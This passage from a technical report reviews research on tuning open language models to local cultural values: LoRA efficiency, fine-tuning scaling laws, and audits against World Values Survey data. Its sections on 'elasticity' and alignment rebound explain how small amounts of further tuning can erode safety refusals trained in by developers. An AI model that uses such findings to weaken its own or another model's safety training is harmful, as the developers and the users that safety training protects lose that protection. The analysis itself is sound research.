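Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested the idea on one family of modern models, Qwen2.5. They built a version of LoRA that can shrink to a single trained number by sharing it across all the layers, and used reinforcement learning to improve the models at mathematics. With 16 trained numbers, the 3B model made 29 per cent of the gain from full tuning, averaged over six tests. With 13, the 7B model made 66 per cent. With about 200, the gap narrowed, to 80 per cent for the 3B model and 87 for the 7B. These shares are approximate,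 because the scores for the untuned and fully tuned models come from another team's evaluation. The choice of baseline matters a lot. The paper's headline result, 91 per cent on a set of word problems with 13 trained numbers, is a gain of 15 points over one reported starting score and less than 4 over the other.

Most local tuning is supervised, and the result was much weaker with that method. On the same word problems, supervised tuning of the 7B model reached 83 per cent by changing 13 numbers and 84 by changing 120, compared with 91 and 95 for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised tuning needs changes 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. They attribute this to the supervised model having to learn every word of the example answers, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

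Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge and that tuning only had to change their style, for instance by making their solutions longer. If that is right, a ministry can expect tuning to require few trained numbers when the model already contains detailed knowledge of the country, and a larger model probably contains more. Training so few numbers cannot supply knowledge that pre-training left out, such as local funeral customs.

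### The fine-tuning scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, proposed one for tuning:

L = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

L is the loss after tuning, N is the parameter count and D is the number of tuning examples. E is the part of the loss that neither a larger model nor more data can remove. A, α and β come from fitting the formula to results, and the exponents α and β describe how fast the loss falls as the model and the data set grow, respectively. Because the model and data terms multiply, doubling the data removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, L − E, at every model size.

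The Google team trained its own models with 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B and 16B parameters in the same way on the same text. Few other studies vary size and little else. The team tuned the models to translate from English into German and Chinese and to summarise news. It then fitted the law to the four smaller sizes and checked it on the 16B model.

The law gives a price for size in examples. Two models reach the same loss when N^α × D^β is the same for both. If one is twice as large, it can therefore manage with fewer examples by a factor of

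2^(α/β)

For full tuning on German translation, α is 0.52 and β is 0.15, so α/β is 3.47 and doubling the model's size cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of 11. Tuning a 4B model on 150,000 examples would then have the same effect as tuning an 8B model on about 13,600. The factor is very different for the other tasks and methods.

| Task and method | α (size) | β (examples) | Saving in examples when size doubles |
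|---|---|---|---|
| German translation, full tuning | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11-fold |
| Chinese translation, full tuning | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5-fold |
| Summaries, full tuning | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7-fold |
| German translation, LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22-fold |
| Chinese translation, LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 5,400-fold |
| Summaries, LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13-fold |

The 5,400-fold saving in examples is an artefact of how little more data helped LoRA on that task. With β at 0.025, doubling the number of examples cuts the reducible loss by less than 2 per cent, so making up for a smaller model would take an enormous number of extra examples.

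Even the smallest factor in the table would matter to a ministry. The cost estimates above put 10,000 hand-written examples at $17,000. If an 8B model needed a fifth as many examples as a 4B, the ministry would save more than $13,000 on writing and pay 92 cents more for the LoRA run, and either model fits on one chip. But this applies the law far outside the conditions it was fitted to. Zhang and colleagues fitted full tuning to data sets of 100,000 examples and upwards and LoRA to 8,000 to 100,000, all for tasks with a reference answer. They say that the law is empirical, without theoretical grounding, and that open-ended tasks may behave differently. Its predictions for the 16B model were far off in some cases, especially for LoRA on Chinese, where that model's pre-training had also been unstable. They also chose the learning rates on the 1B model and reused them at the other sizes.

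In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) report a more recent test. They tuned six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B on four business data sets of 5,000 examples each and swept the learning rate at every size. Loss again fell as a power of model size, with exponents of 0.31 to 0.40 for LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 for full tuning. The full-tuning exponents fall in the upper half of the earlier full-tuning range (0.24 to 0.52), and the LoRA exponents overlap the top of the earlier LoRA range (0.11 to 0.36), though the margin of error is wide with six points per curve.

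They then tripled the examples, from 5,000 to 15,000, at 4B, 8B and 14B. Loss fell by about 20 per cent on one data set and 8 per cent on the other, and by nearly the same fraction at all three sizes, as a multiplicative law predicts. Larger models started from a lower loss, but the proportional drop depended far more on the data set than on the model. If we ignore the irreducible part of the loss, the two drops correspond to a β of about 0.20 and 0.08.

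O'Neill and colleagues also found that the gap in loss between LoRA and full tuning narrowed from 0.008 at 0.6B to 0.003 at 32B, which fits the idea that larger models need simpler changes. But their adapters still trained 3 to 13 per cent of the parameters, far more than 13 numbers. The best LoRA learning rate was the same from 0.6B to 32B, so a team can look for it on a small model. That rate was about 33 times the best rate for full tuning, whereas Thinking Machines Lab reported ten times.

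Mixture-of-experts models behaved like an ordinary model whose size is the geometric mean of the active and total parameters:

equivalent size ≈ √(active × total)

That gives about 158B for the 671B mixture with 37B active parameters. The experiments only included mixtures of up to 235B parameters and ordinary models of up to 32B, so this figure is a guess.

All these results concern loss. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss generally went with answers that were judged better when the model and method stayed the same, but that loss was not useful for comparing model families. A ministry therefore can't use it to choose between a Qwen and a Llama. Nobody has fitted a scaling law to value distance.

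What a model learned in pre-training also affects how much tuning can achieve. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, describes a rival formula with a term for "pre-learned data", meaning how much of the task's data a model has in effect learned before tuning. That term could be low for a small country at any model size, because little text about the country exists. In image models, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pre-training data mattered most, then model size, then tuning data. Zhang and colleagues ranked model size above pre-training data, but also put tuning data last.

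### Elasticity

The scaling laws do not cover what happens to behaviour the model already had. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training easily disturbs behaviour learned from a small data set but hardly changes behaviour learned from a large one. They call this elasticity, because the model tends to spring back towards what it learned in pre-training.

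Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it compactly, by giving short codes to likely continuations, so the compression rate (compressed length divided by original length) serves as a measure of how well the model has learned a data set. Take a large data set D₁, such as the pre-training text, a small one D₂, such as the examples used for safety training, and a still smaller D₃, which is the new tuning. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. The theorem compares how fast the model's compression of the first two changes as D₃ grows:

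change on D₂ ≈ C × k × change on D₁

where C is a constant. Suppose the developer used a trillion tokens for pre-training and a billion for safety training. Then k is 1,000, and the ministry's 30 million tokens would disturb the safety training up to 1,000 times as much as the pre-training, if C were 1.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, both feel the same force, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness:

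force ∝ stiffness₁ × stretch₁ = stiffness₂ × stretch₂

In this theory, the size of a data set acts like the stiffness of a spring. Pre-training uses far more data than safety training, so nearly all the change from further tuning occurs in what the model learned from safety training.

The theorem is weaker than the picture suggests. It describes a model trained on all three data sets together, whereas in practice, tuning comes afterwards, when the model no longer sees the earlier data. It also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow the same heavy-tailed curve in every data set, which the authors name as their main theoretical limitation. In the proof, the constant C equals 1/a², where a describes the shape of that curve and is assumed to be large. If a were 10, a thousandfold difference in data would produce only a tenfold difference in disturbance.

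The paper also uses signs inconsistently. It subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so a higher score should mean better compression, but it then treats a rising score as damage. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than it supports the claim that both are losses, and that claim depends on the experiments.

The formula does not include model size, which enters through a separate assumption that larger models can capture longer stretches of text perfectly. The ratio k would be the same for a 4B and a 70B model trained on the same data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the larger one to be more elastic.

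### The experiments on size

Ji and colleagues first tested whether models resist training. They saved copies of a model at successive points during supervised tuning, then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three data sets, though some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). Model size had no clear effect on the difference, which was wider for the 13B version of Llama 2 than for the 7B version in four of nine comparisons and narrower in five.

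To test rebound, the researchers first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers to dangerous questions. They then trained the same models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had received more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster with a little negative training and ended up lower. After the initial drop, the decline slowed.

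The team repeated this on Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters to test the effect of size. The larger the model, the faster its trained behaviour declined at first and the slower it declined afterwards. The same pattern appeared on film reviews when they used direct preference optimisation for the second stage, and when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. A 72B Qwen model also rebounded, but that run was meant only to check that the effect exists at that size.

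The claim about size depends on three small models from one family, and other factors could produce the same curves. A larger model may learn more from the same positive examples and so have further to fall. If all three sizes used the same learning rate, it may have been too high for the larger ones; O'Neill and colleagues found that large models are the first to become unstable when the rate is too high. Differences in pre-training could also matter. In a separate test on TinyLlama, a small model with published checkpoints, rebound grew with the amount of pre-training text while the model's size stayed the same. That result does agree with the theorem, since more pre-training raises k.

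The published version, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), states in its abstract that elasticity increases with model size, yet Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative analysis of this relationship to future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats the claim, relying on Ji and colleagues' experiments, and extends the framework to single training examples. An independent replication across a wide range of model sizes would be much more useful than another citation.

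### A rival account of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without reference to the size of the original data sets. They follow the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, such as a refusal, and split the change in it during supervised tuning into two forces. The driving force depends on whether the new examples look more like the model's aligned answers or its non-aligned ones. The rebound force comes from the model's own habits. In the simplest case, at each point in the text, it is

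rebound = −p₊ × c₊ + p₋ × c₋

Here p₊ is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned and p₋ the probability that it won't. The concentrations c₊ and c₋ measure how narrow each kind of answer is, from near 0 when the next token could be almost anything to 1 when it is always the same. When the result is negative, the model moves away from alignment.

If a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests, nearly always in the same words, so that c₊ is 0.8, and c₋ is 0.1, the rebound is −0.72 + 0.01, or −0.71. If its refusals were more varied, with c₊ at 0.2, the rebound would be −0.17. In experiments on safety training, less varied data went with stronger rebound, as the formula predicts. The prediction about variety is probably more useful to a ministry than the claim about size, because a ministry can vary the wording of its training examples at any model size.

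This formula also has no term for parameter count. Size could still have an indirect effect, for example if larger models give a narrower range of answers after the same training. That would explain the Qwen results, but the quantity to measure would then be how narrow the answers are.

Huang and colleagues also found that models regain lost alignment faster than they first learned it. They observed this effect for safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment. Earlier training still affects the distribution of a model's answers even when its visible behaviour has changed back. A ministry that damages a model's safety training may therefore be able to repair it with less data than the developer used. A bad habit that someone has trained away may also return quickly. The derivation assumes that training examples influence one another in a stable way throughout tuning. This assumption was tested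 on full tuning of base models over short runs, which is not how most ministries would work.

### Tuning that can be undone

If larger models do change more easily, the ministry would need fewer examples to move a 70B model towards local norms, but those examples might also do more to weaken the refusals that the developer trained in. Safety training was a modest change to a pre-trained model, and nothing in these accounts implies that it is harder to overwrite than any other such change.

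Ordinary tuning can cause this kind of wear. O'Neill and colleagues measured how well Qwen3-8B followed general instructions after full tuning on customer-support data. It scored 0.73 after two passes through the data and 0.34 after eight, while its performance on the support task did not suffer. LoRA eroded instruction-following about as much as full tuning did. The researchers recommend adding fresh examples rather than making more than about two passes. The models they tested had 8B parameters or fewer, so the ministry cannot infer from this result whether a 70B model would fare worse.

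The local tuning is just as vulnerable to later training. In the spring analogy, the ministry's 30 million tokens form a much weaker spring than the billion tokens of safety training in the example above. If the ministry later tunes the same model to answer questions about a new tax, the model could lose the local norms first. But the analogy leaves out the order of training, and the model may retain its most recent training better than the amount of data alone implies.

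A common remedy is replay, mixing some of the earlier data into each new round of training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replay helped by a fairly consistent amount at every model size tested, and suggests that a team could find the best mixture on a small model and use it on a large one. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English, then French, then German. With replay and Reptile, a method meant to stop new updates from working against old ones, the larger models adapted best without sacrificing what they had learned before. That counts against a simple rule that larger models forget more. However, continued pre-training uses far more text than local tuning, and the earlier knowledge in this study was general language ability, not refusals.

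Undoing a tuning on purpose differs from losing it by accident. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) reports that, when tuning had altered the weights, attempts to restore the original behaviour left larger models further from it than smaller models in the same family. This need not contradict Ji and colleagues, because a large model may drift back quickly towards its general pre-trained behaviour and still be hard to restore exactly. The ministry can avoid the difficulty by keeping a copy of the original model, or by keeping its LoRA matrices separate so that it can switch them off.

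## Audits of untuned models across sizes

Local tuning starts from the answers a model already gives, so the ministry would like to know whether larger models start closer to local opinion. Researchers test this by putting survey questions to released models without training them further. In one such audit of six models from the same family, the larger models' answers were closer to national survey results. Another audit, which used a different measure and different families, found no consistent link between alignment and language ability, which usually grows with size.

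### Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models' answers to 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey with those of people in 66 countries and regions. They gave each model five examples with random percentages to show the format, then asked it to write the percentage of people who would choose each option. Their alignment score is one minus the value distance.

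The study tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B and 72B parameters. Alignment across countries rose with size, except for the 1.5B model. The table gives the detailed results for China and Germany as value distances. In the prompted columns, the whole prompt was in the country's language, with instructions to answer as people there would and five examples showing real national answers.

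| Qwen2.5 | China, no prompt | China, prompted | Germany, no prompt | Germany, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.281 | 0.265 | 0.264 | 0.249 |
| 1.5B | 0.243 | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| 3B | 0.239 | 0.207 | 0.260 | 0.219 |
| 7B | 0.204 | 0.164 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| 14B | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 72B | 0.173 | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.108 |

Without a prompt, nearly all the improvement came by 14B. The 72B model was only 0.01 closer to China and slightly further from Germany.

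Across model families, size is a poor guide to these distances. DeepSeek-V3, with 671B total parameters, was 0.205 from China and 0.172 from Germany, about the same as the 7B Qwen model. DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size but was trained to reason, was 0.183 from China and 0.146 from Germany, roughly level with the 14B Qwen model.

### Closeness to the average

The unprompted questions were in English and named no country, so each model gave a single set of answers, which Liu and colleagues compared with all 66 populations. When a larger model's answers are closer to those of nearly every country, they have moved towards the middle of human opinion, which doesn't require the model to know more about individual countries such as China or Germany.

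Liu and colleagues also measured how close each country is to the average of all countries' answers, which contains almost nothing specific to any one country. DeepSeek-V3, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, was no closer than this average to any country, and it was further from most. The better models were closer than the average to only a few countries, such as the United States and Canada.

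The score also depends on how a population's answers are distributed. In the four-option example used earlier, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people chose the four options. A model that gave 25 per cent for each would have a value distance of 0.17, about what the 72B model scored for China. If 90 per cent of people chose the first option and 10 per cent the second, the same even split would score 0.47. Any model that spreads its answers out will therefore appear to represent countries with divided opinion better than countries where people largely agree.

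Some of the rise with size may also come from the task. Writing plausible percentages in a fixed format takes some skill with numbers and instructions, which a 0.5B model may lack whatever its training text contained. Liu and colleagues found that using fewer examples, changing the percentages in them or shuffling the options barely changed the results, but they report these checks only for the large models.

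Small and large models perform worst on similar sets of countries. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an earlier audit of the 2B Gemma 2 model in eleven countries, in which the model was much more accurate for Czechia and the United States than for Libya, Nigeria or India. All the large models that Liu and colleagues tested were far from the norms of Libya, Egypt, Myanmar and Bangladesh.

### Gemma and OLMo in four languages

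Rystrøm and colleagues used a measure on which a model cannot score well by guessing an even split on every topic. They ranked the topics by the share of a model's imagined respondents in favour, and correlated this ranking with the survey's. A score of 1 means the model puts the topics in the same order as the population, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Their prompts named no country, so language was the only cue, because, they argued, real users rarely state their nationality.

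Each model produced 300 responses per language, of which between 111 and 299 were usable, and GPT-3.5 labelled the imagined opinions as for or against. The highest scores were only around 0.4. Most of the surveyed countries correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model could have scored far higher by ranking the topics as people in almost any of these countries do.

The link between language ability and alignment held for Gemma in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, but for OpenAI's models only in English. The larger Gemma models also leaned less towards American values when prompted in Dutch, where the link was negative for OpenAI's models. In the published version of the study, Rystrøm and colleagues added OLMo models of 7B to 32B from the American institute AI2, and the results for that family were also inconsistent.

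Self-consistency, meaning how closely a model's stances matched when it was asked about the same topics again, predicted alignment better than language ability did. People's answers, resampled from the survey, correlated with themselves at 0.66 to 0.84, and every model scored lower. A larger model might therefore appear better aligned simply because its answers are less random.

### Why the two studies disagree

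The results disagree less than they appear to. Gemma and Qwen2.5 improved with size. The inconsistent results come from OLMo and OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's are successive commercial releases rather than one design at several sizes. Rystrøm and colleagues also tested language ability rather than parameter count.

Differences between countries probably explain little of the disagreement between the two studies, since the link held for Gemma in all four languages. However, neither study tested the other's model families across sizes on the same countries. The different measures are a more likely cause, because a model that moves towards the middle of the scale on every question can reduce its value distance without ranking the topics any better.

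The model family also matters. OLMo's training text is mostly English, which may limit what a larger OLMo learns about Denmark. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest another explanation, that language ability helps only up to a threshold, and they proposed testing this on Qwen2.5. The unprompted Qwen results flatten after 14B, which fits their suggestion, but these results use a different measure and include detailed figures for only two countries.

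Even when model size is fixed, the way researchers prompt a model and sample its answers can greatly change the result. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave 143 survey questions to four models of 7B to 9B. He scaled all answers from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between each model's mean answers and the population's. By this measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. A 7B Mistral model differed from Americans by 0.022 when it gave reasons first and he sampled many conversations, but by 0.188 when he took only the most probable token at each step.

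The setting with the best averages also had an unnatural pattern of answers. Libovický compared how answers to different questions correlated in the model's responses and in the survey. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may also tend to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral model's pattern was 1.62 away from the Americans', whereas the patterns of any two national populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The value distance can be low despite this problem, because it treats each question separately.

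### Telling a model who is answering

A national average is of limited use to a ministry that wants its model to represent disagreement among citizens. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, tested whether models could predict individual answers from a persona. They took 600 respondents and 21 questions from a 2012 American election survey, and gave each respondent's profile to Llama 2 and Tulu 2 models of 7B, 13B and 70B. Every respondent answered the same questions, so the models could distinguish them only by their profiles.

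A simple regression fitted to the real answers shows, for comparison, how much of the variation the profile can explain, which was 72 per cent for presidential vote. Across the questions, the best 70B model captured 81 per cent of what the regression explained. Most of the other 70B models were similar, but the 7B and 13B models did "much worse". No model beat the regression, and even the best made little use of profiles that explained less than a tenth of the variation.

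This is the clearest sign in these audits that size helps a model represent differences between people, but it comes from models released in 2023 and from American voters, whose choices are unusually easy to predict from their profiles. When Hu and Collier asked models to predict how toxic particular people would find online comments, adding a persona reduced the average error of the preference-tuned Tulu 2 from 1.81 to 1.20 points on a five-point scale at 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.92 at 70B. But the share of variation explained did not rise at either size. The 7B model's predictions moved closer to the typical rating but did not distinguish better between raters.

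### Prompting instead of tuning

A prompt needs no training run, and the ministry can change it in a minute. If its chips are mostly idle, the extra tokens cost almost nothing. In the Qwen2.5 results, prompting could also help more than a large increase in size. The prompted 14B model was closer to both China and Germany than the unprompted 72B model.

Larger models gained more from the full prompt for China, where the value distance fell by 0.015 at 0.5B and by almost 0.06 at 14B and 72B. The results for Germany showed no steady pattern across sizes. The prompt reduced the distance by about 0.04 at 3B and 72B but increased it slightly at 1.5B and 7B. Merely telling Qwen2.5 in English to answer as someone from the country changed the distance by less than 0.01 at every size. The same instruction reduced GPT-5's distance from China by 0.06, so Qwen2.5's weak response is not typical of all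 models.

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* compares hand-written prompts with prompts optimised by software. For the paper, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States repeated on open-weight models a test that Tao and colleagues ran on OpenAI's models in 2024. The test uses ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride, to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The model's answers place it on the same map, and its score is the straight-line distance between its position and the country's.

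The hand-written prompt was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. For the optimised prompts, a second language model proposed instructions, and the software kept those that brought the answers closest to the survey positions of a training set of countries. The researchers then measured the distance between answers and survey positions for countries outside that set. The table gives average distances for the better of their two optimisers, first with a small model writing the instructions and then with a large one.

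| | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 (17B active) | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.15 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0.97 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Optimised, 1B writer | 1.50 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Optimised, 120B writer | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

Within the GPT-OSS family, the 120B model gained more from the best optimised prompt than the 20B (1.79 against 1.42), but it started further away, and the two ended at about the same distance. The two differ less in size than their names suggest, because both are mixture-of-experts models, with 5.1B and 3.6B active parameters. By the geometric-mean rule described earlier, they should behave like dense models of about 24B and 9B.

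The size of the model that wrote the prompts mattered more consistently. With this optimiser, the 120B writer wrote better prompts than the 1B writer for all five models, and the 1B writer's prompts were worse than the hand-written one for three of them. A ministry could therefore rent a large model briefly to write the prompt and then serve a small one. It should still try the simple sentence first, because that sentence beat every optimised prompt on Llama 3.3 70B.

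Averages can hide prompts that fail badly. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested Llama models on tasks such as recognising offensive posts in different cultures, and found that the 70B did better than the 8B on Arabic but worse on Bengali. With the 70B, a cultural prompt raised the score for offensive Arabic from 76.9 to 81.8 but cut the score for Bengali threats from 30.7 to zero. The zero looks more like a breakdown in the model's answers than a cultural judgement, and the ministry would discover it only by testing in its own language.

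### Audits above 100B

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 101 survey questions. They used 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Egypt and French in Canada. The comparison cannot show an effect of size because only Qwen3's size is public. It does show that very large models still depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

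Qwen3-235B had a value distance of about 0.32 from the national surveys when the questions were in English and named no country. Telling it to answer as a person from the country reduced this to 0.297, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer reduced it to 0.283. Asking GPT-5.4 for the same kind of prediction reduced its distance from 0.34 to 0.27. Answers about religion and gender roles improved most, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

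These distances are much larger than those for Qwen2.5-72B, but that does not mean the newer model is worse, because Wedgwood and colleagues took one answer per question, and a single answer cannot match a divided population. In the four-option example, even the best single answer has a value distance of 0.27.

They also found that asking Qwen3-235B in the local language, without naming a country, increased its distance from the survey answers of that language's speakers from 0.311 to 0.345. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that switching to the local language improved alignment in more than 82 per cent of cases. The results may differ because of the form of the answers or the choice of languages, since Arabic and Spanish each cover several countries. Either way, the ministry should name the country in the prompt rather than rely on the language to imply it.

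The open-weight models above 100B in these audits date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-OSS is the only one compared at two sizes in or near that range, so the audits give little basis for predicting how the largest open models of 2026 would differ from their smaller versions.

### Starting score and ease of tuning

A good audit score does not prove that a model will be easy to tune. A model whose answers are already close to the survey's has less room to improve, and it may have scored well by giving middling answers that tuning would have to replace. A poor score can come from an easily fixed problem, such as answers in the wrong format. In a similar case, Adilazuarda and colleagues found that their base model improved after tuning partly because it produced fewer unusable answers.

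How a model responds to prompting may be a better clue. If naming the country in the prompt brings the model's answers much closer to the survey, the model has already learned some of the relevant knowledge in pre-training, and tuning may only need to make those answers the default. If no prompt helps, the knowledge may be missing, and tuning on survey answers alone will not teach the model much about the country. This inference is plausible given the earlier finding that tuning mostly draws out what a model has already learned, but none of these audits tested it by tuning the models.

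A ministry can improve its own audit by scoring an even spread across the answer options and the average of all surveyed countries as baselines on the same questions. If a 70B model beats a 4B model but loses to the all-country average, the ministry cannot yet conclude that the 70B model represents the country.

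## Experiments that tune models to local values

The best way to find out whether size makes a model easier to tune is to train several sizes of one model on the same local data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with three sizes of Qwen in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. All three improved, but the 32B model ended up no closer to national survey results than the 14B. Most other experiments compare models from different makers. In one, an 11B model moved towards local opinion and a 4B model moved away from it, but the two runs differed in so many other ways that size may have had little to do with the result.

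### Tuning for the worst-served groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to improve models for the people those models represent worst. For each model, they chose the five of their 63 demographic groups with the largest value distances on the question about God's importance. Some groups had as few as ten respondents, so a large distance could be due to chance. To account for this, they resampled the respondents many times and ranked the groups by the low end of the range of distances. The five groups were all American for Bielik-11B and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B.

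Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, matched Chinese respondents poorly before tuning. It gave nearly everyone a 7 or 8, although 52 per cent of Chinese respondents choose 1. Its average distance from the Chinese groups was 0.436, the largest for any pairing of model and country in the study.

Each training example paired a group's profile with a survey question on a subject other than religion, such as politics or family, and gave the group's most common answer. So any improvement in the ratings of God's importance would have to carry over from other subjects. The table shows the change in average value distance, where a minus sign means a closer match.

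| Groups | Bielik-11B, tuned on five American groups | Qwen3-4B, tuned on five Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups in training | −0.058 (−16.8%) | +0.082 (+13.9%) |
| Chinese groups not in training | +0.077 (+50.2%) | +0.085 (+27.6%) |
| Slovak groups | −0.032 (−10.4%) | −0.001 (+1.6%) |
| American groups not in training | +0.008 (+6.3%) | −0.047 (−13.5%) |

Bielik moved closer to all five of its target groups, and the shift was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.002). Qwen3-4B moved away from four of its five target groups and hardly changed relative to the fifth. With only five groups to compare, that result was not statistically significant after the correction (p = 0.09).

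### Where the error went

Tuning raised Bielik's ratings whatever country the profile named. Slovaks' ratings are close to Americans', and the tuned model matched 20 of the 23 Slovak groups better than before. The Chinese are much more secular, and the model's match worsened for 20 of their 23 groups. For Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the distance grew to three and a half times what it had been. The five groups Bielik matched worst were all American before tuning and all Chinese afterwards.

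Tuning reduced Bielik's value distance for some groups and increased it for others. The average over all 63 groups rose slightly, from about 0.232 to 0.245.

The benefit to Americans as a whole was also small, which matters even to a ministry that serves only one country and might not mind doing worse on another. Of the 12 American groups left out of training, results improved for six and got worse for six. Across all 17 American groups, the distance fell by about 0.011, or 4 per cent, compared with 16.8 per cent for the targets. A ministry should therefore test the model on groups it did not train on, and look at each group separately. When Czolgowski and Iyasele pooled all the non-target groups, they found no significant side effect for either model, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

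### Was the 4B model too small?

Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the 4B model lacked the capacity to absorb the cultural signal, though they say they cannot fully separate size from other differences. Their training figures count against this explanation. The final loss was 0.36 for Qwen3-4B and 0.39 for Bielik. These figures are not strictly comparable because the two models split text into tokens differently, but a model with too little capacity should have ended with a clearly higher loss. Qwen3-4B seems to have learned the training answers well enough, but what it learned did not help with the question about God.

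The researchers write that the training pushed Qwen3-4B towards lower, more secular ratings, and that its earlier preference training worked against this. But in their plots for one group of elderly Chinese men, the tuned model's ratings are higher than before, which suggests another explanation. A general upward shift in ratings would move the model away from the Chinese and towards the Americans, which is what happened. The training data could have caused such a shift if the most common Chinese answers on other subjects were often high numbers, because the model might then have learned to give high numbers whatever the question. Czolgowski and Iyasele did not test this.

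Training on the most common answer is also a problem because the test scores the whole spread of answers. The most common American rating is 10, but the average is 6.7. A model that always answered 10 would be (10 − 6.7) / 9 = 0.37 from the Americans, further than the untuned Bielik's 0.29. The most common Chinese rating is 1 and the average is 2.8, so a model that always answered 1 would be (2.8 − 1) / 9 = 0.20 from the Chinese, less than half of Qwen3-4B's 0.44. So Bielik improved by moving part of the way towards 10, but its score would have been worse than before tuning if it had always answered 10.

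The runs also differed in other ways. Qwen3-4B started much further from its targets (0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.32 to 0.37 for Bielik), its targets lived in a different country, and its maker had trained it differently. The comparison also depends on a single test question.

Other results show that a 4B model can learn from survey answers. Zhang and colleagues tuned six models, including Qwen3-4B, and their agreement with the survey rose by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. The largest model, the 9B Gemma 2, gained least. This test was easier than Czolgowski and Iyasele's because the models answered for new people but on topics covered in the training data.

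### Three sizes of Qwen on the same data

Cao and colleagues avoided the mismatch between training and scoring by training on the whole spread of answers. They gave a model a question, its lettered options and the name of a country, and read off the probability that it assigned to each letter as the first token of its answer. LoRA tuning then reduced this loss:

loss = Σ p(people) × log [ p(people) / p(model) ]

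The sum runs over the answer options. The loss is zero when the model's probabilities equal the survey's percentages, and it grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people choose. In Andorra, for example, about 15 per cent of people say they are very interested in politics, 29 per cent somewhat interested, 28 per cent not very interested and 28 per cent not at all interested. A model that gave each answer 25 per cent would have a loss of 0.03. A model that put 90 per cent on the most common answer and split the rest equally among the other three would have a loss of 1.09.

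The training data covered 150 questions and 46 countries, and the tests used new countries, new questions or both. The researchers tuned three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers), two versions of the 8B Llama 3, and two sizes of Vicuna, an older model built on Llama 2. The table gives average value distances. For the last column, the researchers replaced the country in the test prompt with another chosen at random.

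| | Untuned | Tuned | Tuned, wrong country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.082 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.098 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.095 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.101 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 0.136 | 0.067 | 0.076 |

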